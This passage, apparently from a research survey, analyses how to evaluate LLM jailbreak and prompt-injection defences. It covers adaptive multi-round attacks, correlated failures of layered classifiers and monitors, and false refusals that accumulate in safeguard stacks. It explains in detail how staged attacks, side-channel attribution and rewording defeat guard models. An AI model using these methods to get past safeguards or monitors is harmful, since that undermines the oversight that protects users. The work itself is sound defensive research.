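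These percentages are imprecise. When the researchers repeated the full attack with a new random seed, the totals were the same, but about a quarter of the individual behaviours changed from success to failure or the reverse. The difference between hidden and visible replies was 2 points for the undefended model (p = 0.85) and 7 points for the layered defence (p = 0.31). Neither is statistically significant, and the p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −8 to +12 points and −5 to +19 points, respectively. Reading the replies may have added nothing, or it may have added up to 19 points against the layered defence, about half of the rise.

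The attacker may also have been too weak to use the feedback. Mistral-7B is a small model from an earlier generation, and it received only the beginning of each reply. A stronger attacker might identify which part of a request caused a refusal and change only that part. The targets were also small and easy to break. Undefended Qwen gave harmful answers to a third of the benchmark prompts on the first try, so the attacker had little need to learn from feedback. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help defenders much. That is reasonable for Qwen, but a hidden-reply test on one 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a general rule.

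### Attacks on agents over several rounds

Results from stronger models look different. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each as both attacker and defender. Their 21 scenarios concern prompt injection and information leaks rather than jailbreaks. In one, an author uses text to try to get an AI reviewer to accept a paper, and in another, a coding assistant has to keep a previous user's password secret. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all the earlier ones, while the defender had no memory of them.

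In the first round, Opus and GPT-5.4 failed in none of the contests and Gemini failed in 1.0%. After 15 rounds, the attack success rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising.

The timing of the successes shows that later attempts were better than the opening ones. Of 945 contests, 3 ended in success in the first round and 32 more in the next two. If every attempt at a given scenario had the same chance of success, the first round would have produced the most successes, because the easiest contests end first. This improvement alone does not show that the attackers learned from the replies, since they could also see their own earlier attempts and avoid repeating them.

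Jain and colleagues directly tested the role of memory in three scenarios. Given 15 attempts, attackers who could see their previous attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history won none of 36. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is small, and two of the wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

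The two experiments removed different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Qwen result. Bayoumi and colleagues hid the target's replies but told the attacker that each attempt had failed, so it could revise its approach. Jain and colleagues also took away the attacker's own earlier attempts. A model that receives the same instructions 15 times with no memory is likely to write similar attacks each time, and if that kind of attack doesn't work, repeating it achieves little. The result from Jain and colleagues shows that the history of attempts and replies matters as a whole, but how much of its value comes from the defender's replies is still an open question.

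The attacker's strength probably matters too. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins with history and GPT-5.4 in the other 2, out of 18 contests each. If frontier models differ this much in how well they use a history, a 7-billion-parameter attacker is a poor guide to how much a strong one would gain from seeing replies.

Repeated attempts also succeed less often when the target remembers earlier ones. In a separate test with Opus as the attacker, giving the defender a memory of the conversation cut the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. An attacker who can open a new session for every attempt avoids this.

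In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed the attacker's information piece by piece. They trained a prompt-injection attacker and gave it up to three attempts at each of 1,187 tasks. The target was Qwen3.5-9B without special training.

| What the attacker could see | ASR |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Everything except how the target had just behaved | 36.8% |
| History from other tasks in place of its own | 36.0% |
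| Everything except its own earlier attempts | 35.8% |
| No history and no record of the task so far | 29.6% |

Hiding the target's latest behaviour lowered the attacker's score by 2 points, and hiding everything lowered it by 9. The two kinds of information seem to substitute for each other, since losing either one has little effect. Oddly, history from unrelated tasks was nearly as useful as the right history. It may have prompted the attacker to vary its approach, or the attacker may have relied on what it could still see of the current task.

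The attacker achieved about three quarters of the full ASR without any feedback. However, it had trained with feedback, so removing it put the attacker in an unfamiliar situation, and the comparison may overstate the value of feedback. Each figure also comes from a single run, so differences of 1 or 2 points between the middle rows mean little.

### When feedback does not help, or misleads

An attacker that uses feedback can even do worse than one that starts again each time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes automated attacks on a Gemini model guarded by a monitor for cyber misuse. The attacker had ten turns and saw its whole history. This included whether each attempt had got past the monitor and whether the model had then given a harmful answer, so the attacker could tell which stage had stopped a failed attempt.

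The researchers compared the adaptive attack with simply repeating its first turn. They ran each of 100 requests from 20 different starting points, counted how often the first attempt succeeded, and used the repeated-attempt formula to calculate how often independent repeats would succeed. Repetition did better at every number of turns above one. Estimating each request's chance of success from 20 samples tends to make the formula's result slightly too low, so the comparison if anything favours the adaptive attacker.

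Improving the attacker's instructions raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but repeated independent attempts still did better than attempts that used feedback. Only a version that also showed the attacker successes and failures from other runs did better than repetition, and the margin was negligible. One likely reason is that an attacker that reads its own failures keeps adjusting a poor idea, while independent attempts start from different ideas. The result depends on the attacker as well as on Gemini, and a better attacker might have used the same history more effectively.

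*D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that makes feedback misleading rather than hiding it. The defence rewrites the target's answers to keep their meaning but make the attacker's judge score them wrongly. Against X-Teaming, an attack that refines its prompts over several turns using a judge's scores, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 72.2% to 17.0%, even though the attacker had told the judge that answers might have been rewritten.

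That 55-point fall doesn't measure how much feedback helps an attacker, for two reasons. First, many attacks of this kind stop once the judge reports full success, so a judge that wrongly reports success can end the attack early. When the attacker kept going regardless, the defence still reduced the ASR from 73.0% to 30.8%, a fall of 42 points. Second, even then the attacker relied on the misleading scores, and one who ignored them and tried varied prompts might do better. False feedback can therefore be worse for the attacker than none, so corrupting feedback could have a large effect even if hiding it has a small one.

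### What a fixed test set measures

The case against fixed test sets does not depend on how much feedback adds. A fixed set usually contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers often use similar attacks to build their defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that this encourages overfitting, where a defence gets better at recognising known attacks but not at stopping new ones. In their experience, defences with near-zero scores on public test sets were often among the easiest to break.

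Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. On Llama, Bayoumi and colleagues measured static ASRs of 8.0% for the self-reminder and 7.0% for spotlighting, too close to tell apart. With ten attempts allowed, the ASRs were 16.3% for the self-reminder and 31.3% for spotlighting, so someone choosing by the static results could easily have picked the defence that was about twice as easy to beat.

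Successful attacks often work only on the system they were made for. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them without adapting them further. The replays worked 67% of the time on the original target and 12% of the time on the other models. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed each one once against Llama behind the same defence. Only 7% succeeded. A test set built from attacks on one model can therefore make another model look much safer than it is.

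The replays also show that an attacker may need feedback to find an attack but not to use it. Recorded sequences worked again on the same model two thirds of the time, with nobody reading the replies. A person who obtains such a recording can run a non-adaptive attack that works because of the feedback someone else used to find it.

Fixed tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, give every system the same questions, and can show whether an update has made an old attack work again. They can also give a fair estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds. In all eight combinations that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, the adaptive attacker's first attempt scored within 7 points of the static rate. But the static rate is not a fair estimate of the success rate of an attacker who can make repeated attempts.

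### Separating the causes on frontier systems

The experiments that take information away from the attacker agree better than their headlines suggest once they are sorted by what the attacker lost.

| Experiment | What the attacker lost | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayoumi and colleagues, undefended Qwen | The target's replies | 72% | 70% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues, layered defence | The target's replies | 48% | 41% |
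| Zhang and colleagues | The target's latest behaviour | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All history and the record of the task | 38.8% | 29.6% |
| Jain and colleagues | Replies, verdicts and its own attempts | 36% | 0% |

Attackers that couldn't see the target's responses but could see their own earlier attempts did only slightly worse. Attackers that could see neither did much worse in one case and moderately worse in the other. Much of the benefit that researchers attribute to feedback may therefore come from the attacker remembering what it has already tried. The Gemini result is consistent with this if its independent attempts were already varied enough that memory would have helped little.

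The benefit of memory also seems to depend on how often first attempts succeed. Memory helped most in the contests between frontier models, where first attempts almost never worked, and helped little or not at all where a fifth or a third of them did. These attackers read full replies, which can reveal far more than a yes-or-no response. As noted earlier, a yes-or-no response carries little information when nearly everything fails, so the same attackers might have learned much less against a filter that returns only a stock message.

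None of these experiments establishes how much feedback adds when the target is a frontier model behind several classifiers. An experiment to establish this would use the same attacker model, requests, judge and number of attempts in every condition. In the first condition, the attacker would make independent attempts with no memory of earlier ones. In the second, it would see only its own earlier attempts. Further conditions would add the verdict, then the layer that blocked the attempt, and then the full reply. Running each condition with and without a description of the defence would separate the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of feedback, as the MELON test did for one defence.

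Another useful condition would give the attacker replies to somebody else's requests, as Zhang and colleagues did. If those replies work as well as the real ones, the benefit comes from having something to react to rather than from learning about the target. The attacker should be a strong model, because Opus and GPT-5.4 used the same kind of history so differently.

Such a test needs to be larger than the existing ones. In the layered Qwen test, judging by the p-value, about 35 of the 100 behaviours had different outcomes with and without replies, mostly by chance. With that much noise, researchers would need about 560 behaviours to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. Well-defended systems are harder to test, because the comparison is uninformative if no attack succeeds in any condition. Researchers would need to make enough attempts to get some successes even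 without feedback, and each attempt costs money and may be flagged.

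## How much protection several layers give together

Developers often test safeguards one at a time and measure the share of attack attempts that get past each one. To judge a whole pipeline, they need the share that gets past all of them. The simplest way to estimate this is to multiply the separate shares. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the estimate for the pair is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

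By this argument, many mediocre layers can be safer than one good layer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a more modest example with made-up rates. The model refuses 60% of direct attacks, the input classifier blocks 70% and the output classifier blocks 50%, so $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5$, or 6%, of the attacks get through.

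Multiplying is correct only if an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Dung and Mai point out that if the ten techniques always fail together, all ten give no more protection than one. Real layers often share weaknesses. Darapaneni and colleagues mention classifiers built on the same family of models, and classifiers that cannot read the same transliterated language.

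### The two-layer identity

For two layers, a short formula covers every case between these extremes. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attempts that get past each layer, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between getting past one and getting past the other. If each request gets one attempt, and every attempt that gets past both layers produces a harmful answer, then

$$\text{ASR} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

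The first term is the product rule, and the second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the layers fail together than they would if they were independent. The formula is exact for any fixed set of attempts, regardless of how the layers work.

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$, the square root is 0.09:

| Correlation between the layers | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.009 | 1.9% |
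| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.045 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which is usually considered weak, nearly doubles the ASR. But a correlated second layer can still be worth having. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the ASR from 10% to 5.5%, stopping nearly half of the attempts that the first layer misses. Adding a layer that only blocks can't raise the ASR on a fixed set of attempts, and it lowers the ASR whenever it catches an attempt that the other layer misses. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of defences for language-model applications, found that some attacks in every setup it tested were caught by only one of three defences, so the three together did better than any one alone.

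The correlation between two layers' misses means little without the miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attempts and the other misses 50%. The correlation can then be at most 0.33, and at that value the worse layer adds nothing, because it misses everything that gets past the better one. If the two layers were equally good, the second would still be quite useful at a correlation of 0.33.

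Some designs use other formulas for correlated layers. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, takes a weighted geometric average of the miss rate the layers would have together if they were independent and the miss rate of the worst layer. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, a weight of 0.5 gives a combined miss rate of 3.2%. An ordinary correlation of 0.5 would give 5.5%, so treating the weight as a correlation underestimates how many attacks get through.

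Developers can look for layers that fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifiers with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also improved detection more than combining the two classifiers.

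### How difficulty alone makes layers fail together

Two layers can share no data, code or design and still fail on the same requests, because some requests are hard for any safeguard to judge. Suppose one harmful request in five is ambiguous, and each layer misses half of the ambiguous requests and none of the others. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests overall. If the layers fail independently on the ambiguous requests, a quarter of them get past both, or 5% of all harmful requests. The product rule, which multiplies the two overall miss rates, gives 1%. The correlation between the layers' misses is 0.44, although neither layer affects the other.

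More generally, let $\theta$ be the chance that a layer misses a given request, and suppose two equally good layers find the same requests hard. Their joint miss rate is the average of $\theta^2$ over all requests:

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is again the product rule, and the variance is zero only if all requests are equally hard. If different requests are hard for different layers, a covariance replaces the variance. The covariance can be zero or negative, and when it is negative, the pair does better than the product rule.

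Engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. According to *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. The accompanying theory attributed this to inputs that are hard for everyone. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes a similar result for redundant systems whose chance of failure varies with operating conditions.

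Some requests are harder to get past safeguards than others. This variation hurts an attacker who only retries, but it helps the attacker when there are several layers, because a request that easily gets past one layer tends to get past the others easily too.

### Gates for agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the product rule on safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

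| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Predicted for the pair | Missed by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The correlation between the two judges is about 0.43 by the identity. Yang also converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules combined with a judge to 1.9 to 2.1. An action referred to a human counts as a miss in these ranges but as caught in the table. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

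Yang's formal test could not establish that rules and judges fail independently. On a set of risky commands from another team, where every layer missed most cases, the failures of the rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Even a layer that fails independently of the others can miss many dangerous actions. The rules were not written to cover cloud services and similar systems, and they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about them.

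A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Yang estimated how much of the judges' joint failure came from the difficulty of the actions, using other layers' errors to identify the hard ones. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which layers Yang used and how referrals to a human were counted. The rest may come from a blind spot the judges share, or from difficulty that Yang's method didn't detect.

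In this study, nobody adapted the actions to the safeguards. Yang warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a dangerous action so that it matches none of the patterns. In that case $p_1 = 1$, the covariance term is zero, and the identity gives $\text{ASR} = p_2$. If the rewording leaves the judge's miss rate at 10.5%, the pair's miss rate rises from 1.3% to 10.5%. The two layers may have been close to independent on the original actions, but that doesn't help once an attacker can get past one of them at will.

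### Three quantities that an adaptive attacker pulls apart

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that claims about layers failing together mix up three quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same requests are reachable past each defence | Attack each defence separately and compare which requests succeed | Whether any single prompt gets past both |
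| Two defences fail on the same input | Give both defences the same prompts | Whether a search aimed at both would find better prompts |
| Success against the assembled stack | Attack the whole pipeline | How much each defence contributes |

The second and third quantities are nearly equal when the attacker sends each prompt on a fixed list once. They differ more when the attacker searches for new prompts against each target.

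Suppose an attacker can get a request past one classifier with one disguise and past another with a different disguise, but no prompt gets past both. Testing each classifier separately would make the pair look weaker than it is, because the request would count as getting past each one even though the two together block it.

Testing two layers on shared inputs can give a correct joint failure rate per prompt and still make the pair look far stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If 0.1% of prompts get past both layers, an attacker who tries 720 independent prompts at that rate succeeds with probability $1-0.999^{720}$, or about 51%.

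If every layer only blocks, any prompt that gets through the whole stack also gets past each layer alone. An attacker with unlimited search could therefore get a request through the stack only if they could also get it past each layer separately. Real searches are limited and partly random, and some safeguards change the model's answer instead of blocking it, so measured success against the stack can be higher than attacks on the separate layers suggest.

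### Seven safeguards on two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each attack three times. The stack had seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
- two probes that read the model's internal activity at different depths
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that checks both the request and the answer
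- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that answers several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority

Their main attack was a genetic search that used the model's token probabilities and the safeguards' verdicts, so it needed more than black-box access. It succeeded on 74% of requests against undefended Vicuna. The guard model cut this rate to 3%, and the altered copies cut it to 65%. Each of the other five safeguards left the rate about the same.

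One of the filters blocked every prompt that carried a well-known type of fixed attack string, but none of the 100 prompts from the genetic search. It would have had a perfect block rate in a non-adaptive test that used the fixed string.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack twice on undefended Vicuna, the two lists of successful requests had a correlation of 0.620. Because no safeguard was present, this baseline measures only how consistently the attack succeeds on the same requests. Excluding the guard model, pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest is only 0.026 above the baseline, and the baseline varied by 0.094 between runs.

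The study found no pair of safeguards whose failures were more correlated than those of two runs against the undefended model. Without that baseline, a correlation of 0.6 would look like strong evidence that two safeguards share a weakness. The safeguards are still not independent. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded on the undefended model lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, so request difficulty accounted for about 71% of it. On Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, difficulty accounted for 34%.

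Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, one filter and one probe blocked none of them. Both passed on the model's own answers, so their correlation was exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 prompts but added little protection, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway.

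Developers who have attacked each layer separately can estimate a stack's attack success rate by counting the requests that succeeded against every layer. On Vicuna, this estimate was too low wherever the test could detect a difference.

| Stack on Vicuna | Best single layer | Estimate from separate attacks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
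| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The six-layer stack did better than its best layer by 7 points, compared with an estimated 17. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger layer. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack's estimated rate was 1.3% and its measured rate was 6.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance in the search may explain much of it. The estimate counts only requests that succeed in every separate attack, so a search that fails by chance is counted as protection. Two runs against undefended Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.620, so by the identity both succeed on about 67%. For two layers that do nothing, the estimate would therefore show the ASR falling from 74% to 67%. This 7-point error is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs, which were 7 to 9 points.

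### A strong layer against a different attack

The guard model provided most of the protection in the full stack, as the check on the answer did in the layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested. How well the guard model worked depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with an attacker model that reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompts. This attacker tested a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

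| Attack on Vicuna | No safeguard | With the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 74% | 3% |
| Attacker model that rewrites prompts | 22% | 19% |

The attacker model's smaller budget explains why it did worse than the genetic search against the undefended target, but not why it did better against the guard. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard flagged the genetic search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the attacker model reworded the request itself until the guard classified it as harmless.

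They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed against it. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard seems to have stopped very little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard, because attacks on defended models started from prompts found against the undefended model and then searched further. Even so, the 2% for the full stack comes from the genetic search, and developers should not expect it to hold against the other attack.

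These results concern single-message attacks on old, weakly protected models. The method also works poorly on strong safeguards, because a layer that almost never fails produces too few failures to measure how often they coincide with another layer's. Seven layers on a frontier model could have very different correlations. The study gives better evidence against estimating a stack's strength from separate tests of its layers than it does for any particular correlation.

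### False refusals in the assembled stack

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through, so false refusals accumulate as layers are added. If layer $i$ wrongly refuses a share $f_i$ of harmless requests and the refusals are independent, the stack refuses

$$1-\prod_i(1-f_i).$$

Two layers that each refuse 5% of harmless requests would together refuse 9.75% if their refusals were independent, but only 5% if they refused the same requests. Overlap therefore reduces refusals for harmless users, although overlap on harmful requests would help attackers.

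Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the full stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The stack refused 83% of them, compared with 8% for undefended Vicuna and 39% for Vicuna with the worst single safeguard. Counting every prompt that at least one layer refused in separate tests gave a lower estimate of 60% for the stack. Independent refusals would have given 81%, so the layers often refused the same prompts in those tests.

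The extra 23 points came from prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke mistaken refusals, the estimated refusal rate was 90%, but the stack refused all but two.

Ordinary users ask fewer suspicious-sounding questions, so they would get fewer refusals than this. But one of the probes blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts even though the researchers had set the filters and probes to block only about 1% of a general set of instructions.

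The guard model alone falsely refused 26% of those prompts, and the genetic search succeeded against it on 3.0% of harmful requests. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the attack's success rate to 2.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised the false refusal rate to 83%.

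## Why attacking one layer at a time can be cheaper

An attacker has to get past every layer, while a defender can strengthen any one of them. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) concludes that this asymmetry favours the defender. The size of the advantage depends on what the attacker can carry over from one layer to the next. A joint attack tries to pass all the layers at once, so if only complete success is visible, a failed attempt leaves the attacker with almost nothing to reuse. A staged attack works on one layer at a time and then combines the results, so the attacker keeps whatever already works.

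### A million tries or three hundred

Suppose a system has three layers, and every attempt has three components, each of which affects only one layer. The attacker picks components at random, and each has a 1% chance of getting past its layer.

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker makes one try and, with probability $1-p$, has to start again. The expected number of tries $E$ therefore satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, so $E = 1/p$.

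An attacker who can see only complete success needs three working components in the same try. The expected number of tries is

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

An attacker who can see each success and keep it finds a component for one layer, leaves it in place and starts on the next. The expected number is then

$$\frac{1}{0.01} + \frac{1}{0.01} + \frac{1}{0.01} = 300.$$

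The exact figure is 298, because a try that passes one layer also tests a component for the next. Each extra layer multiplies the work of attacking all the layers at once, but only adds to the work of attacking them one at a time.

| Defence | Tries if only complete success is visible | Tries if each success is visible and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each passed 1% of the time | 1,000,000 | 300 |
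| The same, with one layer made twice as hard | 2,000,000 | 400 |
| The same three layers and a fourth like them | 100,000,000 | 400 |

With 300 tries, the staged attacker succeeds about 58% of the time and the other attacker about 0.03% of the time. The gap is this large only because each layer is hard to pass. If each layer let through half of all components, the two attackers would need 8 tries and 4.

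Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the argument with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it blindly takes about 50 billion billion tries on average, but only about 500 if a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting.

Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a way of joining a wireless network with an eight-digit PIN, had a similar defect. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the error messages revealed when the first half of the PIN was right. Anyone could also calculate the last digit from the other seven, so an attacker needed at most 11,000 attempts (10,000 for the first half and 1,000 for the second) instead of 100 million. The predictable digit reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 10, and the error messages reduced it by a further factor of about 900.

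A better search method cannot make up for the missing information. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys results on a problem called Needle, in which one candidate is right and all the wrong ones look equally bad. With $|S|$ candidates, every method needs at least $(|S|+1)/2$ tries on average, and trying them in random order without repeats achieves this. If each of the three components has 100 options and only one works, finding the whole combination takes about 500,000 tries on average. Because all failed tries look the same, an attack that adapts to feedback does no better than a list fixed in advance.

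### If the attacker cannot tell which layer blocked an attempt

The figure of 300 tries assumes stage attribution. With partial attribution, the number of tries falls in between. For example, if the attacker can recognise a block by the first layer but cannot tell blocks by the other two apart, the attack takes $100 + 10{,}000 = 10{,}100$ tries.

Even if the system revealed only how many layers an attempt had passed, and not which ones, the attacker would still need only about 300 tries, changing one component at a time and keeping any change that raised the count. If the system reported each layer's result separately on every try, regardless of the results at the other layers, the attacker could test all three components at once and would need about 183 tries.

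Attribution can also be unreliable, for instance if the attacker infers the layer from response time. Suppose each report of whether a component passed its layer is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 random components, about 10 work, and 9 of those are correctly reported as passes, but so are 99 of the 990 that don't work. Only one in 12 reported passes is real because working components are so rare.

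Repeating the test solves most of this problem. The attacker drops a component at its first reported failure and accepts it after four reported passes in a row. Finding a component for each of the three layers then takes about 510 tries, and all three actually work 96% of the time. Counting restarts when they don't, the attacker needs about 535 tries on average, less than twice as many as with perfect reports.

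Most of the reduction in tries comes from retesting only the promising components. An attacker who tested every component nine times and took the majority verdict would need about 3,200 tries. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) discusses the general problem of searching with answers that are wrong at a fixed rate below one half. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer multiplies the number of questions by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the original number. For some problems, including checking whether any item in a list is positive, a searcher who adapts to the answers can avoid that factor.

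These results hold only if the errors are independent. If a component always produces a misleading delay, repeating the test repeats the mistake. If reports are wrong half the time, they carry no information, and the attacker again needs a million tries. A defender who hides which layer blocked an attempt therefore has to hide it well, because a slightly noisy signal is still very useful to an attacker willing to repeat the test.

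### If a working component does not keep working

Stage attribution doesn't help an attacker who has to replace all three components on every try, because each try would still succeed with probability one in a million.

Real cases are likely to fall between perfect reuse and none. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose a component that has worked once works again with probability $r$. While the attacker looks for the second component, only a share $r$ of the tries get past the first layer. For the third component, the share that gets past both earlier layers is $r^2$. The expected cost is

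$$100\left(1 + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r^2}\right).$$

Staging takes about 335 tries at $r = 0.9$ and 11,100 at $r = 0.1$. If a component that has worked is no more likely to work again than a random one, $r$ is 0.01 and the number of tries is back to about a million. Staging can therefore keep most of its advantage despite a fair amount of randomness.

The total number of tries also depends on whether the attacker can reuse the same components across harmful requests. If they work for every request, 300 tries are enough for all of them, but if each request needs new components, ten requests take 3,000 tries.

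### If components disturb each other

In the search problem, a component for one layer has no effect on the others, but in a real pipeline the same model processes the whole prompt, and text added to get past a filter can distract the model from the question. McKenzie and colleagues saw this in their staged attack, which did worse against the undefended model than the persuasive paraphrases did alone. They had optimised each component without preserving the effect of the others.

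Suppose each new component has a 50% chance of spoiling each component already in place. The second component must get past its own layer and leave the first intact, which has a probability of 1 in 200. The third must leave two others intact, which has a probability of 1 in 400. An attacker who tests each new component with the earlier ones in place therefore needs

$$100 + 200 + 400 = 700 \text{ tries}.$$

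An attacker who finds the three components separately and combines them only at the end does worse. All three work together only one time in eight, so if the attacker starts again after each failed combination, the attack takes $8 \times 300 = 2{,}400$ tries on average. An attacker who prepares the components on separate stand-in classifiers runs the risk that they won't work together.

An attacker who can see only whether the whole attack succeeded needs 8 million attempts under the same random disturbance, up from 1 million without it. The disturbance therefore increases the number of attempts for both attacks, but attacking one layer at a time still takes far fewer.

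Dead ends are a more serious problem for a staged attack. The first component that gets past the input classifier might disguise the request so heavily that the model can't understand it, whatever the other components are. The attacker then has to discard that component and return to the first stage. Knowing when to do this is hard, because even without a dead end, 200 attempts in a row with a 1% success rate will all fail about 13% of the time.

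Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact only weakly, so that each behaves almost independently over short periods. Attacking one layer at a time suits a pipeline like this, but some safeguards interact strongly by design. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a safeguard that rewrites the prompt or adds text to it changes what the next safeguard receives. They treat the same safeguards in a different order as a different system.

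### If the defence changes during the attack

A staged attacker also needs the earlier layers to stay the same while working on the later ones. Simon uses two watchmakers to show how much time is wasted when unfinished work is lost. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimates that the first needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, though a full calculation gives about 2,000.

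The attacker is like the first watchmaker if an update to the defence makes every component found so far useless. If each try carries a small probability $u$ of such an update, the expected cost is

$$\frac{(1+u/0.01)^3 - 1}{u}.$$

| Average time between updates | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| No updates | 300 |
| 1,000 tries | 331 |
| 100 tries | 700 |
| 10 tries | 13,300 |

How often safeguards are updated matters only relative to the attacker's speed. A monthly update does little against someone who can make 300 tries in an afternoon. Updating a single layer also creates much less work for the attacker than changing all three, because they have to replace only one component, which takes about 100 tries.

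Limiting the rate of attempts slows every try but leaves the attacker's progress intact. One router manufacturer told the CERT Coordination Center that its devices locked for five minutes after five wrong PINs, and that trying every possible PIN would take about 189 hours. Trying 10 million PINs at that rate would have taken nearly 20 years if the error messages had revealed nothing, so the lock did not restore the protection that those messages had removed.

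### Staged and joint search

A joint attack can use feedback if the attacker can measure how close a whole attempt is to success. The attacker can then change every component together and accept a slightly worse result on one layer in return for a much better one on another. This deals with disturbance directly, because the measure falls when a change that helps with one layer spoils another.

With a good enough measure, joint search can even take fewer guesses than working on one part at a time. In the OneMax problem, a searcher must find a secret string of $n$ binary digits, and each guess reveals how many digits are right. For 1,000 digits, changing one digit at a time takes up to 1,001 guesses. Doerr describes a method that needs about $2n/\log_2 n$ guesses when $n$ is large, which is roughly 200 for 1,000 digits. The searcher makes random guesses without looking at the responses, then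 works out the string from all the counts together, so a rich signal matters more here than adapting to each response.

A black-box attacker rarely has such a signal, because a block doesn't show whether the attempt nearly passed. The attacker therefore needs numerical scores, or a stand-in model that provides them. *DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a prompt against a guardrail and a model together, using local models and sometimes a guardrail trained to imitate the real one. It reports an average of 1.77 queries per successful jailbreak.

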